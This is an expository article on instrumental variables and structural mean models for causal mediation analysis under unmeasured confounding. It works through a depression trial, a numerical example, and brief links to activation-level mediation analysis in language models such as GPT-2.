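# Instrumental variables and structural mean models for mediation with unmeasured confounding, and their use on the internal states of AI systems

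## Direct and indirect effects, and the common cause that biases them

Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, divides the effect of a treatment on an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Psychologists, epidemiologists and economists use it when a trial has shown that a treatment works and they want to know how. The usual method compares cases that differ in the mediator, and its estimates are biased when an unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome.

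Two related tools can sometimes avoid this bias. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation that changes the mediator and has no other connection with the outcome. A structural mean model is an equation for the average effects of treatment and mediator, without modelling the rest of the outcome. Statisticians developed both for data on people. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, where internal numbers stand between an input and an output much as a mediator does between a treatment and its result.

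### A depression trial and a language model

*Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (Small, 2018) uses the PROSPECT study as its worked example. The study tested a way of treating depression in elderly patients at primary care practices. A depression specialist worked with the patient and the patient's doctor, helped both keep to a treatment plan, and gave education and support. Four months later, the patients with a specialist had lower scores on the Hamilton test, a standard measure of depression. The specialist may have lowered the scores by getting more patients to take antidepressants, or in other ways. If the antidepressants account for most of the improvement, a cheaper programme could have the specialist attend only to prescriptions. R denotes the treatment (1 for the 145 patients who got the specialist, 0 for the 152 who did not), M denotes antidepressant use, and Y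 denotes the Hamilton score.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the same scheme to language models, mainly GPT-2. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The changed word is the treatment R, the ratio is the outcome Y, and each prompt is a unit, like each patient in the trial. The mediator M is an activation inside the model.

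A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word, using the lists before it. A single entry in a list is called a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys what can serve as a mediator: one neuron, a whole layer, or a "direction", which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Software can save an activation while the model runs, or replace it before the computation continues. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this with small temporary functions that zero an activation, scale it, add noise to it or swap in a reference value. The model's weights don't change, and the same computation can be run again without the intervention. *Represented but misread* (2026) also relies on repeating a computation with and without the intervention, which a clinician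 cannot do with a patient.

### Effects as differences between potential outcomes

For each unit, let M(r) be the value the mediator would take under treatment r, and let Y(r, m) be the value the outcome would take under treatment r with the mediator set to m. A PROSPECT patient has two potential mediator values and four potential outcomes, of which we observe one each, M(R) and Y(R, M(R)). This notation assumes that how the mediator came to have its value doesn't affect the outcome, so an antidepressant has the same result whether the specialist urged it or the patient asked for it.

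The total effect is the average difference between everyone having the treatment and no one having it, with the mediator left to follow:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

A direct effect is what the treatment does while the mediator stays put, and "stays put" has more than one meaning. The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a single value m for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

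James Robins, whose early papers contain most of these ideas, considered contrasts of this kind in 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The natural direct effect leaves each unit's mediator at whatever value it would have had without treatment:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gives an example of why one might want the natural version. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Patients would still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so fixing everyone's aspirin at a single dose m would not answer the manufacturer's question.

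Indirect effects have no controlled version, because no fixed value of the mediator shuts off the direct path. Pearl's solution was to hold the treatment still and move the mediator from its untreated to its treated value:

NIE(r) = E[Y(r, M(1)) − Y(r, M(0))]

With r = 0 this is the pure indirect effect. NIE(1) minus NIE(0) is the mediated interaction, the extra effect that the mediator has only because the treatment is also present. One of Pearl's imaginary patients shows how much these quantities can differ. The patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Recovery counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, and we assume that aspirin alone does nothing.

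| Effect | Formula for one patient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect, no aspirin | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Controlled direct effect, with aspirin | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect, treatment on | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
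| Mediated interaction | NIE(1) − NIE(0) | 1 |

The natural direct effect and NIE(1) always add up to the total effect, since the term Y(1, M(0)) enters one with a plus and the other with a minus:

TE = NDE + NIE(1) = NDE + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

One can also split the total effect by holding the mediator at M(1) for the direct part, which leaves the pure indirect effect as the remainder. For the aspirin patient, this split makes the whole effect direct, while the first made it all indirect. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they differ by the mediated interaction. They agree when that interaction is zero, as in a linear model without a product term. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find something close to this in GPT-2, where the total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and the pure indirect effect, although the model is far from linear.

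Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome with the treatment on and the mediator at the value it would have had with the treatment off, and it is difficult to observe. A trial observes it only in patients whose mediator the treatment does not change, and nobody can tell who they are. As Pearl explains, one would have to test the same people twice, and two randomised groups cannot replace that. With a neural network, a researcher can run both tests by running the nurse prompt, storing the neuron's value, then running the prompt with "man" and writing in the stored value. The resulting answer is Y(1, M(0)). An analyst who has only a record of past runs, with their activations and answers, cannot do this and faces much the same problem as the trial statistician.

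### Sequential ignorability

To get natural effects out of ordinary data, most analysts assume that the mediator is as good as random. The standard statement comes from Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, who call it sequential ignorability. For r and r′ equal to 0 or 1 and every value m,

{Y(r′, m), M(r)} ⫫ R | X = x

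Y(r′, m) ⫫ M(r) | R = r, X = x

where ⫫ means "is independent of" and X stands for covariates recorded before treatment. Each treatment, and each value of the mediator under it, must also have some chance of occurring in every covariate group. Imai and colleagues proved that the average natural effects then follow from the observed data without any further model. For a mediator with separate values, the indirect effect within a covariate group is

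NIE(r) = Σₘ E[Y | M = m, R = r] × {P(M = m | R = 1) − P(M = m | R = 0)}

The effect within each covariate group is the treatment's shift in the mediator, weighted by the average outcome at each mediator level. Averaging over the groups gives the effect for the population.

Random assignment prevents confounding of the treatment but not of the mediator, because patients and doctors decide on antidepressant use after assignment. Small mentions a likely confounder in PROSPECT. Elderly patients with several other illnesses already take many medicines and are reluctant to add an antidepressant, and those illnesses also make people more depressed. Patients not taking the drug would then do worse for a reason unrelated to it, and the comparison would overstate the drug's benefit. Random assignment balances such illnesses between the two arms of the trial, but not between those who take the drug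 and those who don't within each arm.

Psychology experiments have the same weakness. Imai and colleagues re-examined one in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The experimenters could randomise the story but not the students' concern for public order, and a student's politics plausibly affect both that concern and tolerance for the Klan. In a language model, the rest of the prompt can be such a common cause. Over thousands of prompts, topic and wording influence both a neuron's activation and the model's answer, by many routes through the network.

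Randomising the mediator as well as the treatment would permit estimates of controlled direct effects, but it would not guarantee sequential ignorability. That assumption concerns M(r), the mediator value people arrive at on their own, and how it relates to their outcomes under either treatment, including the one they did not get. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) credits Robins and Richardson with the observation that no experiment can enforce this part of the assumption, even by randomisation. The covariates X must also precede the treatment. If the specialist's visits changed the patients' other illnesses, adding those illnesses to X would not fix the analysis, and the natural effects could not be identified without another assumption, such as a direct effect that is the same at every value of the mediator.

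Many mediation studies do not control for confounders of the mediator and outcome. Of the 53 mediation models in the review *Using Mediation Analysis to Understand How Treatments for Paediatric Pain Work*, only 21 controlled for any. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that 30% of studies considered such confounders and 14% described a sensitivity analysis for confounding, which checks how much an unmeasured cause could alter the answer. Even careful studies rely on sequential ignorability. A 2026 analysis of a randomised trial, *Causal Mediation Analysis of the Effects of Pain Education on Disability*, assumed it and adjusted for age, sex, and baseline pain, disability and mediator values, but a confounder missing from that list could still bias the estimates.

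### The Baron and Kenny regressions

The method that made mediation analysis popular is older than this formal treatment. Reuben Baron and David Kenny proposed it in 1986, and by 2010 their article had over 17,000 citations. It consists of three linear regressions:

Y = a₁ + b₁R + error

M = a₂ + b₂R + error

Y = a₃ + b₃R + gM + error

If b₁, b₂ and g all differ from zero, Baron and Kenny took b₂g as the mediated effect and b₃ as the direct effect. Imai and colleagues showed that this interpretation is correct if sequential ignorability holds, the linear equations are correct, and treatment and mediator do not interact. They also showed that the test of b₁ is unnecessary, since direct and indirect effects of opposite sign can cancel and leave a total effect of zero. An interaction is easy to include by adding a term kRM to the last equation, which changes the indirect effect to b₂(g + rk).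 An unmeasured common cause is harder to handle, as a small invented trial shows.

### A numerical example with a known answer

Let R and X be independent fair coin flips, each coded 0 or 1. R is the treatment and X is some trait of the patient on record before the trial. Let U and e be independent of the coins and of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody measures U, which could be general ill health. The mediator and the outcome follow

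M = 0.5R + RX + U + e

Y = R + 2M + 3U + noise

where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of everything else. The true effects can be read off the equations. With M held still, treatment adds 1 to Y, so the direct effect is 1 for every patient. Treatment raises M by 0.5 in patients with X = 0 and by 1.5 in patients with X = 1, which averages to 1, and each unit of M is worth 2 in Y. The indirect effect is therefore 2 and the total effect 3. There is no interaction between R and M in the outcome, so the choice of split makes no difference.

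An analyst who cannot see U might regress Y on M separately in each of the four groups defined by R and X. Within a group, R and X are constant, so M varies only through U and e, with variance 1 + 1 = 2. Half of that variance comes from U, so for a patient whose M is one unit above the group average, the best linear prediction of U is half a unit above average. This adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the predicted outcome. The regression slope is therefore 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 in every group, although the true effect of M on Y is 2.

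This error biases the estimates of both the indirect and direct effects. The analyst multiplies 3.5 by the average shift in M, which is 1, and reports an indirect effect of 3.5. The total effect of 3 is not biased, because treatment was randomised. Subtracting the indirect effect from it gives a direct effect of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, even though the treatment directly raises the outcome by 1 in every patient.

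Comparing two patients shows why the sign changes. Suppose a treated and an untreated patient in the group with X = 1 both have M = 1.5. This is the average for treated patients in that group, so the treated patient's expected U is 0. The untreated patient is 1.5 above average and has an expected U of 0.75, which adds 2.25 to Y. The direct effect adds only 1 to the treated patient's Y, so the treated patient's expected Y is 1.25 lower. In the group with X = 0, the same comparison at M = 0.5 gives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the average over the two groups is −0.5. Ignoring X and fitting Baron and Kenny's equations to the whole sample changes little, giving a slope of about 3.41 and a direct effect of about −0.41. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the bias.

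### Instruments and the Wald ratio

An instrument lets us estimate the effect of one variable on another without measuring what confounds them. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) defines an instrument by three conditions. We write Z for the instrument and M for the variable whose effect we want to estimate.

- Relevance: Z is associated with M.
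- Independence: Z and the outcome have no uncontrolled common cause.
- Exclusion restriction: Z affects the outcome only through M.

The simplest case is a trial without mediation in which some people do not follow their assignment. One such trial, a case study in *Analysis approaches to address treatment nonadherence in pragmatic trials with point-treatment settings*, randomised 450 villages to receive vitamin A or not, and 20% of people in the vitamin A group did not take the supplement. People who take a supplement may differ in health from people who do not, so comparing the two may give a biased estimate of its effect. Village assignment is random and presumably affects health only through the supplement, so it can serve as Z, with actual use of the supplement as M.

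The estimate is the Wald ratio, which Lousdal (2018), in *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation*, writes, in the present letters, as

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[M | Z = 1] − E[M | Z = 0])

The numerator is the effect of being assigned vitamin A, which is diluted because some people did not comply. The denominator is how much assignment changed the share of people who took it, and dividing by it corrects for the dilution. Suppose, with made-up death rates, that mortality was 2 per 1,000 lower in the assigned villages and that no one elsewhere got vitamin A. The denominator is then the share of people in the assigned villages who took it, 0.8, and the estimated effect of taking it is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 fewer deaths per 1,000. Two-stage least squares extends this to several instruments and covariates.

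*Mixed-effects two-stage residual inclusion methods for individual patient data meta-analysis* stresses that the data can confirm only one of the three conditions, relevance. The other two rest on knowledge of how the instrument came about. Lousdal points out that dividing by a small denominator magnifies any bias in the numerator, so a weak and slightly faulty instrument can do worse than ordinary regression. The three conditions alone yield only a range of possible effects, usually a wide one. Walker and colleagues explain that estimating a single effect requires a fourth assumption, for instance that the effect is the same for everyone.

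An instrument for mediation must change the mediator. A randomised treatment can do this, but it fails the exclusion restriction if it also affects the outcome directly. In the numerical example, the treatment R raises the mediator M by 1 and the outcome Y by 3, so the Wald ratio is 3. The true effect of M on Y is 2, and the ratio wrongly attributes R's direct effect of 1 to the mediator. In 2008 Michael Sobel proposed using the treatment as an instrument on the assumption that it has no direct effect. Imai and colleagues object that researchers often want to find out whether a direct effect exists.

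Kim (2022), in *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis*, therefore asks for a separate variable Z that is also random with respect to the treatment and affects the outcome only through the mediator. In the example, Z could be a third coin that raises M by 1 when it lands heads and does nothing else. Patients with heads and patients with tails have the same U on average, and their average outcomes differ by 2. The Wald ratio gives the mediator's effect as 2 / 1 = 2, and the direct effect is then 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Both are correct even though U is unmeasured. The PROSPECT investigators had no such variable. They randomised only the specialist, and otherwise had only baseline information about each patient.

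## Linear models with an instrument for the mediator

A trial that randomises only the treatment yields one comparison of average outcomes, and even the simplest linear model of mediation contains two unknown effects. Write δ for the direct effect of the treatment and θ for the effect of raising the mediator by one unit. If both are the same for everyone, then

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 0] = δ + θ × (E[M | R = 1] − E[M | R = 0])

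In the numerical example with the two coins and the unmeasured U, this equation is 3 = δ + θ × 1. The true effects, δ = 1 and θ = 2, satisfy it, but so do δ = 0 and θ = 3, and δ = −0.5 and θ = 3.5, the wrong answers from the ordinary regression. Recruiting more patients would give better estimates of the 3 and the 1 but would still leave one equation with two unknowns. The ordinary regression gets its second equation from the confounded comparison of patients within each arm, so an instrument has to supply one that doesn't rely on that comparison.

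### If the treatment has no direct effect

When the direct effect δ is known to be zero, one equation is enough and the treatment itself can be the instrument. *Identification of Causal Parameters in Randomized Studies With Mediating Variables* (Sobel, 2008) gave weaker conditions for this than Paul Holland assumed in 1988. Economists call the absence of a direct effect full mediation, and the data can sometimes refute it.

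Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, show that existing tests of whether the treatment is a valid instrument for the mediator are also tests of full mediation. One of their examples is an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most married men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. The experimenters told some of the men the true figure, then had every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-search service. The informed men were more likely than the others to choose the service, and three to five months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs.

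If the information affected job applications only through the service, and put no man off signing his wife up, it could not raise the share of women who apply for jobs without using the service. Women who would stay out of the service either way would apply at the same rate with or without the information, and any other change would be women moving into the service. In the data the share rose, significantly at the 5% level, so if the information put no man off, it must also have affected applications in another way. Kwon and Roth estimate that it changed the job applications of at least 11% of the women whose husbands would not have signed them up in either case.

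This test allows any amount of confounding between mediator and outcome. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, test a more demanding condition:

Y ⫫ R | M, X

Huber and colleagues prove that treated and untreated patients with the same mediator value M and covariates X have the same distribution of the outcome Y if and only if the treatment has no direct effect on Y and, given X, nothing unmeasured confounds M and Y. Their proof assumes that the treatment is random given X, that it changes M, that there is no reverse causation, and that separate influences never cancel exactly.

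A large enough sample from the numerical example would fail this test, since treated and untreated patients with the same M differ by 0.25 or −1.25 on average. It would still fail without the direct effect, because U alone produces differences of −0.75 and −2.25. A failure therefore does not rule out the treatment as an instrument, since an instrument is useful precisely when M is confounded. The test also depends on the cancellation assumption. If treatment raised M by 2/3 in every patient, the direct effect of 1 would offset the bias of 1.5 × 2/3, and the data would pass even though both assumptions were false.

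The test also needs a large sample to detect violations reliably. In simulations, it rejected about 5% of the time when both assumptions held, as it should. When a confounder explained 20% of the remaining variation, it rejected in 28% of samples of 1,000 and 74% of samples of 4,000. When a direct effect made up 20% of the total effect, it rejected in 21% and 84%. PROSPECT had only 297 patients, so passing the test there would have been weak evidence that the assumptions held.

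The two tests disagree about a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed mothers in rural Pakistan. Seven years later, the treated women had more control over money, and the trial's investigators suggested two mediators: a grandmother living in the home and a better relationship with the husband. Kwon and Roth reject full mediation through either one alone (p = 0.023 and 0.028) but not through both together (p = 0.654). Huber and colleagues reject their own condition for both together (p = 0.013). The two mediators may account for the whole effect but be confounded with the outcome, or there may be a direct effect that Kwon and Roth's inequalities do not detect. Even in the first case, the treatment could not serve as the instrument, because there are two mediator effects to estimate and again only one equation.

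### A second randomisation

The most straightforward remedy is a second randomised variable that changes the mediator, like the third coin Z in the numerical example. Such a coin also lets the analyst drop the assumption that treatment and mediator do not interact. Kim uses the equations

Y = b₀ + b₁R + b₂M + b₃RM + u

M = a₀ + a₁R + a₂Z + a₃RZ + v

with Z and RZ as the instruments for M and RM. This amounts to computing a Wald ratio for Z separately in each arm of the trial. The ratio estimates b₂ in the untreated arm and b₂ + b₃ in the treated arm. Multiplying the first by the treatment's average effect on M gives the pure indirect effect, and multiplying the second by it gives NIE(1). Kim proves that these are the true effects if, given the covariates, they are constant across people.

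Good candidates for Z are scarce. *Refractory depression*, the protocol for a trial of a psychological therapy for depression, mentions two sources. One is genetic variation. For example, researchers have used a variant of the ALDH2 gene that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant to estimate alcohol's effects on health. The other is an extra random allocation between options that may influence the mediator but have no therapeutic value of their own. Such options are hard to find. A weekly phone call reminding elderly patients to take their tablets would increase antidepressant use, but the company it provides may also relieve depression.

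### Multiplying a baseline covariate by the treatment

Most trials have no second randomisation, but they do record each patient's characteristics before treatment. If these characteristics predict how much the treatment will change the mediator, and if δ and θ are the same for all kinds of patient, then each kind of patient gives a separate equation in these two unknowns.

*Using Instrumental Variables Analysis to Learn More from Social Policy Experiments* (Gennetian, Bos and Morris, 2002) explored the use of instruments for mediators in random-assignment experiments and discussed site, age and gender as covariates for this purpose. *Modelling treatment‐effect heterogeneity in randomized controlled trials of complex interventions (psychological treatments)* (Dunn and Bentall, 2007) developed instrumental variable methods for therapy trials, in which patients attend different numbers of sessions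 and form stronger or weaker alliances with their therapists. Albert (2008) published a version for mediation. In these models the effects were the same for every patient. Small (2011) allowed them to vary and identified the assumptions this requires.

The instrument in this method is the product RX, and the covariate X may itself affect the outcome. For example, patients with a long history of depression may well do worse regardless of treatment. But the method assumes that the direct effect of treatment and the effect of each unit of the mediator are the same for patients with different values of X.

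Trial designers can plan for an instrument for the mediator. *Designing trials of complex interventions for efficacy and mechanisms evaluation* describes a "mediated moderation" design, which includes a potential instrument among the baseline measures, and a "parallel trials" design, in which several trials test different interventions using the same measures.

### Small's model and conditions

For patient i, Small's model in the present letters is

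Yᵢ(r, m) = Yᵢ(0, 0) + δᵢr + θᵢm

Here Yᵢ(0, 0) is the outcome with no treatment and the mediator at zero, δᵢ is the patient's own direct effect, and θᵢ is what one unit of the mediator does for that patient. The averages of δᵢ and θᵢ are δ and θ. Small also assumes that the baseline outcome is linear in the covariates, E[Y(0, 0) | X] = α + βX. The observed outcome is then

Y = α + βX + δR + θM + ε

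and the error term has three parts:

ε = (δᵢ − δ)R + (θᵢ − θ)M + {Yᵢ(0, 0) − E[Y(0, 0) | X]}

Ordinary regression gives biased estimates when M is correlated with ε, as happens when ill health affects both M and Yᵢ(0, 0). The product RX is a valid instrument under random assignment and the following conditions.

- IV-A1: RX improves the linear prediction of M from R and X. In symbols, E*(M | R, X) ≠ E*(M | R, X, RX), where E* is the best linear predictor.
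- IV-A2: the average effects do not depend on the covariates. That is, E[δᵢ | X] = δ and E[θᵢ | X] = θ for every value of X.
- IV-A3: among patients with the same treatment and covariates, the level of the mediator is independent of its effect, Mᵢ ⫫ θᵢ | Rᵢ, Xᵢ.

One of Small's covariates for PROSPECT is whether a patient had used antidepressants before. IV-A1 then requires the specialist to change antidepressant use by a different amount in past users than in other patients. IV-A2 requires that antidepressants help both groups equally on average, and that the specialist's other work does too. IV-A3 fails if, among similar patients, those whom antidepressants help most are more likely to take them.

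### Why the product is uncorrelated with the error

Small proves this by showing that each part of ε averages zero among patients with the same R and X. This is enough because a quantity with that property is uncorrelated with anything computed from R and X, including their product.

The direct-effect part, (δᵢ − δ)R, has conditional average R × (E[δᵢ | R, X] − δ) given R and X. Because assignment is random, knowing R gives no information about δᵢ, so E[δᵢ | R, X] = E[δᵢ | X]. This equals δ by IV-A2, so the average is zero.

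The mediator part is the product of (θᵢ − θ) and M, and the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. IV-A3 makes it so within each group:

E[(θᵢ − θ)M | R, X] = E[θᵢ − θ | R, X] × E[M | R, X]

The first factor on the right is zero by random assignment and IV-A2, just as for the direct effect.

The last part of ε is the patient's baseline outcome minus the average for that patient's X. Random assignment makes the baseline outcome independent of R given X, so this part also averages zero. This step doesn't restrict how Yᵢ(0, 0) is related to M, so the product remains a valid instrument however strongly an unmeasured illness affects both.

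IV-A3 is weaker than sequential ignorability. In Small's model, sequential ignorability makes M jointly independent of Yᵢ(0, 0), δᵢ and θᵢ, given the treatment and covariates. IV-A3 keeps only the independence from θᵢ. In PROSPECT, it therefore allows other illnesses to confound antidepressant use and depression, provided the drug would help patients with those illnesses as much as it helps others. If θᵢ is the same for everyone, as in the numerical example, IV-A3 holds automatically.

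However, the instrumental variable conditions as a whole are not weaker than sequential ignorability, which allows the effects to differ between past users of antidepressants and other patients. IV-A2 rules this out. The analyst therefore replaces an assumption about why patients take the drug with one about how the effects of the drug and the specialist vary between patients.

### Solving the example in two stages

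The numerical example satisfies all of these conditions. X predicts how strongly treatment raises M, and it has no bearing on either effect. A large trial would show these averages:

| Group | M untreated | M treated | Effect on M | Y untreated | Y treated | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each row gives an equation:

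2 = δ + 0.5θ

4 = δ + 1.5θ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives θ = 2, and substituting this back gives δ = 1. Both are correct even though U is unmeasured. The subtraction amounts to a Wald ratio for the product RX, which divides the difference between the groups in the effect on Y by the difference in the effect on M, or (4 − 2) / (1.5 − 0.5).

Two-stage least squares does the same with any number of covariates:

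1. Regress M on R, X and RX, and compute the predicted value M̂ for each patient.
2. Regress Y on R, X and M̂. The coefficient on M̂ estimates θ, and the coefficient on R estimates δ.

In the example, M̂ is 0.5R + RX. It depends only on the two coin flips, R and X, so the second regression compares patients whose U is the same on average. If the analyst left RX out of the first stage, M̂ would be a weighted sum of R and X. Both are already in the second regression, so it could not separate the effects of the three variables and would have no unique solution. This is the same problem as before, with one equation and two unknowns.

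The standard errors from an ordinary second regression are wrong because it computes the residuals with M̂ instead of the patient's actual M. If the size of the error varies with X, Small recommends "sandwich" standard errors, which allow for this. If a baseline variable improves precision but does not satisfy IV-A2, Small includes it in both stages but does not multiply it by R.

The method needs only group averages, which has two useful consequences. First, random error in measuring M does not shift these averages, whereas in an ordinary regression it would pull the slope towards zero. Dunn and Bentall's methods allow for such error in the measured alliance between patient and therapist. Second, the effects on M and on Y can be estimated from different sets of people. Li and Wang (2026), in *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis with Separately Observed Mediator and Outcome under Unmeasured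 Confounding*, estimate natural effects from one data source that records M and another that records Y, with instruments common to both. They need a no-interaction condition and a further condition for combining sources that differ in their covariates and treatments.

With more than two groups, the equations become points on a line. Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, plots each group's effect on the outcome against its effect on the mediator. The slope of the line estimates θ and the intercept estimates the average direct effect. The groups may be kinds of people, sites where researchers repeated the experiment, or doses of the treatment, such as one, two or three letters urging people to vote. Fu allows direct effects to differ between groups, provided that they are uncorrelated with the effects on the mediator. This relaxes IV-A2, but the estimates approach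 the true values only as the number of groups grows. One of Fu's applications has only six sites, and with so few, the direct effects can easily be correlated with the effects on the mediator by chance.

### The bias when exclusion fails

Let the instrument change the mediator by π, and suppose that it also changes the outcome by d along some other path. The Wald ratio is then

(θπ + d) / π = θ + d/π

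If the instrument affects the outcome other than through the mediator M, the estimated effect of M on the outcome is biased by d/π, where d is that separate effect and π is the instrument's effect on M. A larger sample does not reduce this bias. The estimated direct effect of the treatment is biased by −d/π times the treatment's average effect on M, because the estimated direct and indirect effects must still add up to the total effect.

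For a covariate-by-treatment instrument, d is the difference in direct effects between the groups. If treatment in the example instead directly adds 1 to the outcome when X = 0 and 2 when X = 1, the effects on Y become 2 and 5, and the two equations give θ = 3 and δ = 0.5. The true θ is 2, and the true δ is 1.5 on average. Since π is 1, the bias in θ is 1, which is smaller than the bias of 1.5 from ordinary regression. If treatment changed M by only 0.2 more in one group than in the other, the same difference in direct effects would produce a bias of 5.

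IV-A2 also fails if the mediator has a larger effect on Y in one group. If each unit of M adds 2 to Y when X = 0 and 2.5 when X = 1, and the direct effect is again 1, the effects on Y are 2 and 4.75. The estimate of θ is then 2.75, which is higher than the true value in either group.

Such differences are easy to imagine. Patients who respond to a specialist by taking their tablets may also respond more to the specialist's encouragement. In a multi-site trial, staff at some sites may deliver every part of the treatment better than staff at others. *Using the MSMM-IV Model to Estimate Mediator Effects*, a conference paper on instruments built from site and treatment, describes the exclusion restriction as often indefensible.

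Small's response is a sensitivity analysis. The analyst supposes that the direct effect rises by τ_R, and the mediator's effect by τ_M, for each unit of X. Subtracting these supposed differences from the outcome gives

Y − τ_R R(X − E[X]) − τ_M M(X − E[X])

and the analyst runs the two stages on this new outcome. In the example with direct effects of 1 and 2, the right choice is τ_R = 1 and τ_M = 0. The subtraction changes the group effects on Y from 2 and 5 to 2.5 and 4.5, and the equations then give θ = 2 and δ = 1.5, as they should. With two groups the data cannot reveal the right τ_R and τ_M, so the analyst tries a range that experts find plausible. The PROSPECT estimates turn out to be fairly sensitive to this choice.

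### Weak instruments

An instrument can satisfy the exclusion restriction and still give a biased estimate if it barely changes the mediator. Suppose that treatment in the example raised M equally in both groups, so that the product RX had no effect on M. The measured effects on M would still differ a little in any finite sample, because U and e never balance exactly between groups. If the treated patients with X = 1 happen to be in worse health, their M is higher and so is their Y. Each unit of M that arises from such chance imbalances comes with 3.5 units of Y on average, as in the ordinary regression. When an instrument is weak, these imbalances account for much of the variation in M̂, and the estimate is biased towards the ordinary regression estimate. The confidence intervals also contain the true value less often than they should.

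The usual check is the F statistic for the product terms in the first stage, which measures how much they improve the prediction of M relative to chance. Small reports thresholds from James Stock, Jonathan Wright and Motohiro Yogo:

| Covariates multiplied by treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F should exceed | 8.96 | 11.59 | 12.83 | 15.09 | 20.88 | 26.80 |

Above the threshold, a test of θ at the nominal 5% level should reject a true hypothesis at most 15% of the time. The chance of wrongly declaring an instrument strong enough is at most 5%. PROSPECT's two products have an F of 27.13, well above the threshold.

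The number of patients needed depends on how much the effect on M differs between groups. In the numerical example, where the difference is 1, about 260 patients give an expected F just above 9. If the difference were 0.2, reaching the same expected F would take about 6,500 patients.

Even a strong enough instrument can give an imprecise estimate. With 260 patients and the noise term in the outcome set to zero, the standard error is about 0.74 for the instrumental estimate of θ and about 0.09 for the ordinary regression slope. The corresponding intervals are roughly 2 ± 1.5 and 3.5 ± 0.2, and the narrower one does not contain the true value of θ.

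Adding more covariates or treating every site as an instrument to gain strength can increase bias, because each additional product lets the first stage fit more noise. This is why the thresholds rise with the number of instruments. The conference paper on site-by-treatment instruments reports that their finite-sample bias is in many cases larger than with a single instrument.

When the effects on M and Y are estimated from separate samples, their sampling errors are unrelated, and the slope shrinks towards zero instead. Fu gives the shrinkage factor as the variance of the true effects on M divided by the sum of that variance and the average sampling variance. To correct for the shrinkage, Fu recommends deliberately adding more noise, observing how the slope changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

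### Overidentification tests

Two groups give two equations in two unknowns, which have a solution whether or not the assumptions are true. A third group makes it possible to check the assumptions, because three points need not lie on a line. An overidentification test assesses whether the points deviate from a line by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the example also includes a group in which treatment raises M by 2.5. If δ = 1 and θ = 2 in every group, the total effect in this group must be 6. An observed effect well away from 6 would show that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The direct effect or the mediator's effect might differ in one group, or the effect of M on Y might not be linear.

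Some failures leave the points exactly on a line. The last two columns of this table show what happens when the direct effect grows in step with the effect on M:

| Effect on M | Total effect if δ = 1 throughout | Direct effect if it grows with the effect on M | Total effect in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The total effects 2, 5 and 8 lie exactly on a line with slope 3 and intercept 0.5. The data therefore pass the test at any sample size, but the estimate of θ is 3 although its true value is 2. Each pair of groups gives the same wrong answer because d/π is 1 for each pair. This is plausible in practice, since patients who respond more strongly to a treatment in one way may well respond more strongly in others. Fu's condition rules out this correlation, but the test cannot confirm that the condition holds.

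Huber and colleagues found another case in which two biased estimates agree. One can estimate a total effect either by adjusting for covariates or by combining the treatment's effect on the mediator with the mediator's effect on the outcome. Under full mediation, an unmeasured cause of both treatment and mediator biases the two estimates by the same amount, so comparing them cannot detect the bias.

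Economists also use the line to test full mediation. If there is no direct effect, each group's total effect should be proportional to that group's effect on M. Kwon and Roth note that this check is valid only if the mediator's effect is the same in every group, and that it does not use the restrictions that full mediation places on the data within each group. Their test uses those restrictions and does not require covariates or constant effects.

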